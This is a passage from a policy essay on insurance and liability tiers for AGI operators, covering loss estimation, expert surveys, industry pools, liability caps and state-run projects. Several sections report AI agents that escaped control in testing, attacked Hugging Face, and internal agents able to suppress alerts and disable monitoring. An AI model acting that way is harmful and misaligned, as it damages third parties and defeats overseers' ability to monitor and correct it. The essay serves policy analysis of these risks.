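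The shape of the curve matters just as much. The invented curve and the steeper one both give a $1 billion loss a 1 in 100 chance, so no one could distinguish them using a record of how often losses reach that size. But at a probability of 1 in 10 million, their MPLs differ by a factor of more than 300.

Losses above the MPL would also be a much bigger problem for AI than for launches. For the invented rocket with a $90 million MPL, they averaged about $8 per launch. On the invented AI curve, each tenfold range of losses adds about $23 million to the average yearly loss (1/100 × $1 billion × the natural logarithm of 10). Covering the part of a loss between $100 billion and $1 trillion would therefore cost as much on average as covering the part between $1 billion and $10 billion. If nothing limited the size of a loss, the average would be infinite.

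### Asking experts

Trout's 2024 proposal would replace the missing data with a regular survey, perhaps annual. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Independent experts and the AI developers would estimate how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The results would set the fee for each training run.

Developers would have a reason to call their models safe, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which they give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Respondents earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 10% of respondents to choose "at least 1 in 1,000" and 25% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so those who hold a view usually expect it to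 be more common than the group predicts. They can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most others do too.

The proposal has further safeguards. Most respondents would have no stake in the result, and the agency could ignore a developer's own estimates when it set that developer's fee. Developers would face heavy fines for colluding, and whistleblowers would receive rewards.

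A regulator could adapt the survey to produce an MPL by asking for the yearly chance of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The answers would form a curve relating the size of a loss to its probability. The scheme rewards respondents for reporting their beliefs honestly, but honest beliefs about very rare disasters can still be badly wrong. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs more testing. Finding enough independent respondents may also be difficult, since virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, according to Trout's 2025 article.

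The regulator would also need a rule for combining the experts' estimates. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 100, and the other half put it at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives an MPL of about $50 billion at a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean, a common alternative that gives less weight to the high estimates, is 1 in 1,000, which gives an MPL of $10 billion.

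### Borrowing from cyber insurance

Insurers already calculate a "probable maximum loss", but usually for events much more likely than one expected once in 10 million years. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to estimate the losses from AI disasters expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's of London and a Cambridge research centre have done for cyberattacks. On the invented curve, those losses are $1 billion and $2.5 billion. A regulator could defend such figures more easily than one for a 10-million-year event, although they would leave out the largest disasters.

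*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes the mathematical tools for modelling linked failures as mature. One of them, the copula, lets a modeller estimate each customer's losses separately and then specify how strongly the worst losses occur together. The paper finds no historical data on AI catastrophes for estimating that link and recommends using data on cloud outages and similar events instead.

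Such events at least show how costly a software failure can be. Trout's 2026 article puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at some tens of billions. But two events across the whole software industry are of little help in estimating the chance that one AI operator will cause the next.

### Incident reports and capability tests

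Incident reports could eventually provide better probability estimates, but companies do not publish all of them. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. The state also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

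Even a complete record of small incidents would reveal little about disasters. If 80 losses of control had caused no catastrophe, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe at about 4% per incident. That limit would apply only to similar systems, and AI changes so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's.

Capability tests are more up to date, and Trout and colleagues suggest using the results to set premiums. Testing an AI system is also much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. But a capability test does not show how often a system will do harm. Some failures may also go undetected. California's lawsuit cites an OpenAI report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

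*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then uses models' results on hacking tests to estimate how much AI would increase it. It combines these estimates in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. This approach suits crimes that already have a known cost. If one type of attack costs $10 billion a year and AI raises the expected harm by half, the increase is $5 billion a year. There is no such baseline for losing control of an advanced AI system, so the method could not estimate that loss.

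### The numbers so far

The few published figures for insuring AI disasters are mostly assumptions. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI companies and assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in such bonds want to earn several times their expected loss, so the article estimates that companies would have to pay them 10% to 14% a year. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

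The total therefore depends on what the companies might be willing to spend, and a larger budget would buy more cover even if the danger stayed the same. If investors bought the bonds, the price would be some evidence of how much risk they saw. At the article's usual markups, a 12% payment would imply an expected loss of 2% to 4% a year, but that estimate would apply only to the first few hundred million dollars.

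In a 2025 article, Trout wrote that, after talking to insurers, he expected a few to sell leading AI developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for about 6% to 10% of the insured amount per year. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. An insurer that charges 10% and expects a profit must think the chance of paying the full amount is below 1 in 10 a year. This is a very loose upper bound, because much of the price may reflect uncertainty.

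*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares possible liabilities across the AI industry with the amount of cyber insurance available, but describes its numbers as illustrative. Its evidence on very large financial losses is the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million when its automated trading went wrong. An MPL of $100 billion would be more than 200 times that loss.

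## Setting the tiers and conditions of partial AGI operator liability

Under partial liability, an AGI operator pays for some of the harm it causes, and other companies or the government pay for some of the rest. A designer has to decide how much insurance the operator must carry, who pays for harm beyond that amount, where that help stops, and what conduct forfeits it. The main proposals for AI borrow from nuclear power law rather than launch law, so a designer who prefers the launch regime has to adapt the FAA's rules.

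### Three positions on who should pay

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict, exclusive and limited liability for AI developers when an event causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, they could claim only against the developer, and the developer would owe nothing above a cap. Developers would have to insure against such events.

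Trout argues for exclusive liability partly because it would stretch insurance capacity further. If victims could sue a dozen companies over one accident, insurers would have to reserve money for all of them. With one possible defendant, the same capital can provide more cover. Trout argues for compulsory insurance because a company that can go bankrupt has little financial reason to worry about losses larger than everything it owns. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

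In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for fuller liability. He favours strict liability, with punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a modest accident shows that a company had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for.

Suppose a company's testing practice has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The possible disaster adds $10 million to the expected harm, but the company would go bankrupt long before it paid $1 trillion. If a court would award an extra $100 million in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company's expected liability would rise by the same $10 million.

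A court can calculate the right punitive damages only if it can estimate the chance of the disaster. If one expert said 1 in 100,000 and another said 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $100 million by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change. And if the disaster happened first, nobody would pay the damages. Trout's proposed fee for each training run avoids that last problem because the government collects it in advance, but the fee depends on the same uncertain estimates.

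The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) focuses more on the risk that businesses will be unable to buy cover. It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but introduce it in stages, after collecting better data on incidents. Private insurance and money from the AI industry would pay first.

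The launch regime differs from all of these. It leaves courts to decide whether anyone was at fault, lets victims sue any responsible company, and caps the government's payment but not what the company owes.

### The size of the first tier

A launch licensee must insure up to its maximum probable loss, $500 million, or the most coverage available at reasonable cost, whichever is lowest. An AI regulator could use any of these three limits.

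Basing the insurance requirement on a calculated maximum probable loss (MPL) would tie it to the danger, but the calculation would rarely decide the amount for a large AGI operator. With the invented loss curve and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, two experts' estimates gave MPLs of $1 billion and $100 billion. Both exceed a $500 million ceiling, so the operator would have to insure $500 million in either case. The calculation would still be useful for smaller operators whose systems could do only limited harm, and for deciding how much money the later tiers need.

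Market capacity would give a lower figure. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS. More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

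CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of business insurance. Coverage is excluded for 90 of the 112 combinations.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think the worry is exaggerated. CSIS cites their argument that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice, but the same market is much less likely to soon offer one AGI operator tens of billions of dollars in coverage.

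If the amount of required insurance were based on market capacity, it would also fall whenever insurers lost confidence, which might be just after a serious accident. The public would then have less protection against a danger that insurers had begun to take more seriously.

A fixed sum avoids both problems. A July 2026 report by 37 co-authors, including staff of insurers and AI companies, sketches a system in which private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million. The insurance start-up AIUC led the group and would probably gain customers from compulsory cover, but $500 million is modest for a leading AI company. Congress should index the sum to inflation, since the launch ceiling has lost much of its value.

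The best choice is probably a fixed $500 million for every operator above the licensing threshold, with a lower amount for any operator that can show its MPL is well below that. If insurers would sell only $300 million, the operator would have to cover the other $200 million with money in escrow or a bank's letter of credit. A captive, an insurer that the operator owns, should not count unless its money is out of the operator's reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which CSIS describes as a way of dividing up a balance sheet.

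### Customers, contractors and waivers

The launch waivers work because only a few companies take part in each launch, and all of them know the danger. But an AGI operator may have millions of customers. If a faulty update shut down the businesses of thousands of customers who had all waived their claims, the operator's insurer would pay very little.

Existing contracts already limit AI companies' liability to some extent. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. A customer that paid $100,000 in that period and lost $10 million could recover at most $100,000, apart from exceptions such as copyright claims.

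The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has drafted a model state law that takes the opposite approach to the launch waivers. It would bar liability waivers and void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer of a leading AI model. In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI advises Congress to make each party that is responsible for an AI harm liable for all of it, and to consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnification.

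An AI regime could keep waivers between the operator and the companies that help it build, host or test the system. Customers and anyone else outside the project should count as third parties. Hugging Face did not take part in OpenAI's July 2026 test, so a waiver should never affect a victim in its position.

It is harder to decide whether victims should be able to sue a business customer. A customer's instructions can help cause the harm, and Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American law has not settled how responsibility divides between developers and users. Trout would exempt the customer because its ability to prevent harm shrinks as systems become more autonomous. But that exemption would also protect a customer that deliberately switched off the safeguards. Congress could let victims collect from the operator and let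 the operator recover the money from a customer that knowingly misused the system.

### A free tier, a fee or an industry pool

Launch companies get the second tier free. If the invented AI loss curve also holds for losses as small as $500 million, a layer of protection from $500 million to $20 billion would cost the government an average of about $37 million a year per operator:

1/100 × $1 billion × ln($20 billion ÷ $500 million) = $37 million

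The average federal cost for the hypothetical rocket was about $8 per launch. A free tier might therefore be too small a subsidy to matter for rockets but large enough to matter for AI. The AIUC coalition similarly says the federal terrorism insurance backstop created in 2002 works as a subsidy, and it cites evidence that protected companies take less care.

A fee would remove the subsidy if the government could set it accurately. If every probability on the curve were 100 times lower, the fair fee would be $370,000 instead of $37 million. Operators would have good reason to spend money arguing for the lower estimate. A rough fee that rose with the results of dangerous-capability tests would still be better than no fee, because it would give operators some reason to reduce the risk.

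Private investors would charge much more. AI Frontiers expects catastrophe bonds to cost 10% to 14% a year, so the same $19.5 billion of protection would cost roughly $2 billion to $2.7 billion a year. It also expects such bonds to provide at most $500 million, which is less than 3% of the layer.

That amount could still be useful in the first weeks after an accident, until a slower source of money became available. The bond would need a quick way to decide whether investors had lost their money. An earthquake bond can pay out at a stated magnitude, which seismologists can measure within minutes, but AI accidents have no such scale. A bond that paid out only after courts had added up the claims would lose much of its advantage.

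An industry pool needs little money in advance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant operator first buys private insurance. If an accident exceeds that cover, all the operators pay a share of the rest, up to a limit. The AIUC coalition sketches an AI pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and CSIS would use federal money to cover losses above it.

The pool's main weakness would be its small membership. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so a $20 billion pool would cost $200 million per reactor. Split equally among six AI companies, the same pool would cost each one $3.3 billion. If the company that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other five would owe $4 billion each. A disaster might also make investors abandon the whole industry, leaving those five unable to pay. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring each member to back part of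 its share with a letter of credit.

One advantage of a small pool is that every member would have billions of dollars at stake in its competitors' behaviour. Nuclear operators have a joint safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and circulates good practice. In a case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

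AI companies may find it harder than nuclear utilities did to let one another inspect their operations. Most nuclear utilities served separate regions, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A shared inspectorate with its own staff could keep those methods confidential while warning every member of serious dangers.

Some nuclear regimes add an international layer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Paris Convention draws at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the participating countries together. An equivalent for AI would suit harm that crosses borders, but countries would first have to agree on which accidents it covered.

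### What counts as one accident

The launch regime's limits apply to each launch, which is usually easy to identify. An AI system runs continuously, and one defect can cause harm in many places over several months.

Suppose a defect costs 1,000 businesses $1 million each, and the operator's insurance pays up to $500 million per accident. If this counts as one accident, the insurer pays $500 million and the second tier pays the other $500 million. If it counts as 1,000 accidents, each claim is far below the limit, so the insurer pays the full $1 billion and the second tier pays nothing. Few insurers would sell a policy that left the number of accidents uncertain.

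CSIS recommends that the statute define the type of failure, the total loss that activates the backstop and the official who certifies it. It cites a dispute over about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that a policy exclusion for acts of war applied, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in January 2024.

A good rule would combine all losses from the same defect or the same uncontrolled system within a fixed period, perhaps a year. A court or an independent panel should decide whether an accident qualifies, because an official who also had to find the money would have a reason to say it did not.

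### The cap and the liability above it

A cap can limit what the government pays, as in the launch regime, or what the operator owes, as in Trout's proposal and nuclear law. The difference matters most in the largest accidents.

Trout defends a liability cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already sets one. If the legal cap is well above what the company could pay, and the company must carry insurance, victims should be better off than under unlimited liability with no insurance. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

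But no insurer is known to offer anything close to $200 billion, which is more than 600 times OpenAI's reported cover. Trout's comparison with bankruptcy favours the cap only if operators carry that insurance. A cap also helps the richest operators most, because only they could have paid more.

The table compares four designs after a hypothetical accident with $60 billion in successful claims. The operator has $500 million of insurance and $30 billion of other assets. The layered designs add a $20 billion pool with six equal members and $20 billion of federal money. The launch design uses the current federal cap of $4.18 billion. All figures are in billions of dollars and assume Congress pays its full share.

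| Design | Insurer | Other pool members | United States | Operator's own assets | Victims' unpaid claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited liability, no help | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 29.5 |
| Launch regime | 0.5 | 0 | 4.2 | 30 | 25.3 |
| Layers, operator owes the rest | 0.5 | 16.7 | 20 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Layers, liability capped at $40.5 billion | 0.5 | 16.7 | 20 | 3.3 | 19.5 |

The layered design without a liability cap pays every victim and still costs the operator most of its assets. Adding the cap saves the operator $19.5 billion by reducing victims' compensation by the same amount. That is a strong reason to follow the launch regime in capping only the government's payment.

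The launch approach is also easier to combine with state law, because it caps federal payments and leaves state liability laws alone. If Congress instead capped what an operator owed, it would have to override state laws that allowed victims to claim more. Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes could fit into the same design, provided the operator had to pay them itself. If the pool or the government paid them, the operator would have little reason to change its behaviour.

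Unlimited liability above the tiers may discourage some useful research. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI calls this the strongest objection to strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This assumes developers can collect enough of the benefits to cover those costs. An operator whose system helped cure a disease might receive only a small part of the cure's value. If Congress wants to support such work, it can fund it directly without reducing the operator's liability for accidents.

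### Conduct that forfeits protection

Under the launch rule, innocent victims can lose their federal payment because of a company's wilful misconduct. An AI law should instead have the government pay them first and recover the money from the operator.

"Wilful misconduct" would also need a new definition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal deliberately, even though OpenAI had not told them to break into the company. Some scholars would hold an AI company responsible for its system's acts, as an employer is for an employee's. If a court also treated the agents' intentions as the company's, the misconduct exclusion could remove federal protection from the accidents the tier was meant to cover. The law should therefore define wilful misconduct only by what the operator's staff and managers knew and did.

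Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in August 2026, contains useful wording on when a company should lose liability protection. According to CSIS, the bill would give an AI company some protection from lawsuits if its system had passed an independent check. The company would lose that protection for intentional misconduct, for misleading the checkers about something important, or for hiding serious risks it discovered later. An AGI operator should likewise lose its protection if it hid a loss of control from the regulator or gave false test results for the MPL calculation.

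Operators should not lose protection for ordinary mistakes, since insurance exists largely to pay for them. Gross negligence, a serious failure to take obvious precautions, is a harder case. Making the operator repay only part of the federal money, say 20%, would punish it without making all of its protection depend on whether a court finds its negligence "gross".

Record-keeping should be another condition. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that good documentation makes oversight possible and reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. After an accident, the operator's logs may be the only way to find out whether its managers ignored a warning. If the logs are missing, the law could presume that the managers did ignore one.

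### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Trout expects insurers not only to pay claims but also to model the ways an AI disaster could happen, inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. The evidence comes mainly from nuclear power, where a single pool of insurers covers liability to the public and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Because the insurers share the risk, none of them can win customers by offering less scrutiny.

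The nuclear record is encouraging, but nuclear plants also have a powerful federal regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety is due to the insurers.

Cyber insurance is a closer match to AI in some ways, but its record is weaker. CSIS reports that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify what customers were doing. Insurers could therefore price the risk better than they could reduce it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude from their study of that record that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. CSIS is more optimistic about insurance in general and points to the fire safety codes that American insurers helped create from 1896.

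Some AI insurers have started to attach conditions to their cover. AIUC, for example, insures only companies that meet its own safety standard, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. This arrangement may well catch careless uses of AI agents, but it is too early to tell whether it prevents serious accidents.

A small first tier also gives an insurer less reason to prevent very large losses. Suppose an operator finds a precaution that makes every loss above $10 billion ten times less likely but doesn't affect smaller ones. On the invented curve, it would cut the average yearly cost of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion from $23 million to $2.3 million. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million would still pay out just as often, so it would save nothing and have no financial reason to offer a discount or insist on the precaution.

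The pool and the government should also have the right to inspect the operator and set conditions, since they would benefit from both. They should not rely on the first-tier insurer alone, because it pays the same amount for every accident that exceeds its limit and so has the least reason to care how large those accidents become.

### A liability cap without a licence

Congress limited the financial risk of launch companies that already needed a licence. The FAA checks the flight path, limits the expected number of casualties and can refuse permission to launch. Those rules still apply even if the federal tier makes a company a little less afraid of lawsuits.

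The United States has no comparable statutory licence for AGI operators. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. On that view, the fear of paying damages is the main safeguard, so capping damages without adding a licence would remove that safeguard without replacing it.

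AI operators also lose less in their own accidents. When a flight fails, a launch company usually loses its rocket and perhaps months of business. An AI company may suffer from lawsuits and bad publicity, but the accident need not destroy anything it owns. OpenAI's models, for example, still worked after the Hugging Face attack. An AI company's liability to other people therefore has to provide more of its incentive to prevent accidents.

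An operator would need a licence before it first ran a dangerous system, even inside its own offices. The licence should require outside tests, prompt incident reports and working controls for stopping the system, and the regulator should be able to suspend the licence. Federal money should become available only after those powers are in force.

Several members of Congress have proposed parts of such a system. The most relevant bill is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as a floor that states may exceed.

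The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That description closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits less well when criminals direct a model to attack someone, because the criminals intended the harm even if the developer did not. Congress would need to specify whose intention counts.

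The draft also provides much of what a licence would need. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As of 4 December, the bill was still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so a second tier that began on the day of passage would protect operators during that time without most of the safety rules.

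Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence in a narrower sense by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not have covered the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Other bills deal with liability alone. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). These bills could help victims win in court, but victims can collect only what the operator can pay, so the bills would work better with an insurance requirement.

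VentureBeat (2025) reported that the RISE Act of 2025 offered developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in exchange for information about their models' training and specifications. The public gets too little in return if developers only have to publish that information. A launch company also has to describe its rocket, but the FAA can then refuse to license the launch.

### A state-owned project run by a contractor

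A government might own an AGI project and hire a company to run it. The United States already uses this arrangement at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Private contractors operate the sites, and the Department of Energy indemnifies them for nuclear accidents and can fine them for breaking its nuclear safety rules.

The state could own an AGI project, regulate its safety, calculate its MPL and pay the claims. A high MPL would make the project look dangerous and expensive, so the officials in charge would have a reason to prefer a low one. The contractor might have little to lose, and no insurer would be checking it or the state.

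Victims might also struggle to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual route for injury claims against the US government, does not allow strict liability claims and bars claims over many policy decisions. Courts can also shield a contractor that followed the government's specifications. As a result, neither the government that owns the system nor the contractor that operates it might have to pay a person it harms.

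**A loss the contractor must bear itself.** Suppose the contractor earns $300 million a year and the government holds back $100 million of each year's earnings for five years. The contractor could pay 10% of every successful claim out of the withheld money, which would reach up to $500 million, until it ran out. Claims of $1 billion would then cost it $100 million. The contract should forbid the contractor to insure this loss or bill the government for it as an operating cost. The contractor would probably ask for a higher fee, which would be reasonable if the extra money also had to stay at risk.

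This penalty would stop growing once claims reached $5 billion. For worse accidents, the government would need other sanctions, such as ending the contract, barring the managers responsible from similar work and recovering payments in cases of wilful misconduct.

A body outside the project should estimate the maximum probable loss (MPL). It needs its own budget, staff with the security clearance to test the system, and more power over the result than GAO has had over the FAA's thresholds. For a state-owned AGI project, the body's estimate could take effect after 60 days unless the responsible minister or secretary rejected it in writing and sent the reasons to the legislature.

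A launch company's MPL determines how much insurance it needs, but the state might not buy insurance, so its figure would determine how much money to set aside for victims. A sharp rise in the figure could require the project to pause until the legislature had considered the increase.

**Published claims.** Secrecy could hide accidents and unpaid victims, particularly in a military project. Each year, the government should publish the number of claims, the types of harm, the amounts requested and paid, and the reasons for refusals. A panel of judges with security clearance could hear cases that depend on secret evidence. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public, which suggests that the contractor should not be responsible for publishing this information. But a government embarrassed by its own project might disclose just as little.

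**A guaranteed fund for victims.** The legislature should provide money for a victims' fund before the system runs, so that payment does not depend on a vote after an accident. The Judgment Fund, a standing US appropriation, already pays most court judgments against the federal government without a new vote. An AGI fund could work the same way but pay claims without proof of fault. It should cover losses from the first dollar, since there may be no private insurance to pay first.

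The fund should also accept claims from abroad. No treaty like the Liability Convention covers AI, so if an American project shut down Mexican hospitals, the patients' compensation might depend on what US law had promised.

These safeguards would be weaker if one department controlled all of them. The independent body should report to the legislature, the fund should have separate trustees, and neither should need the project's permission to publish. These measures would make the danger of a project harder to hide and ensure that some money was available for the people harmed, but they would not force a determined government to stop the project.
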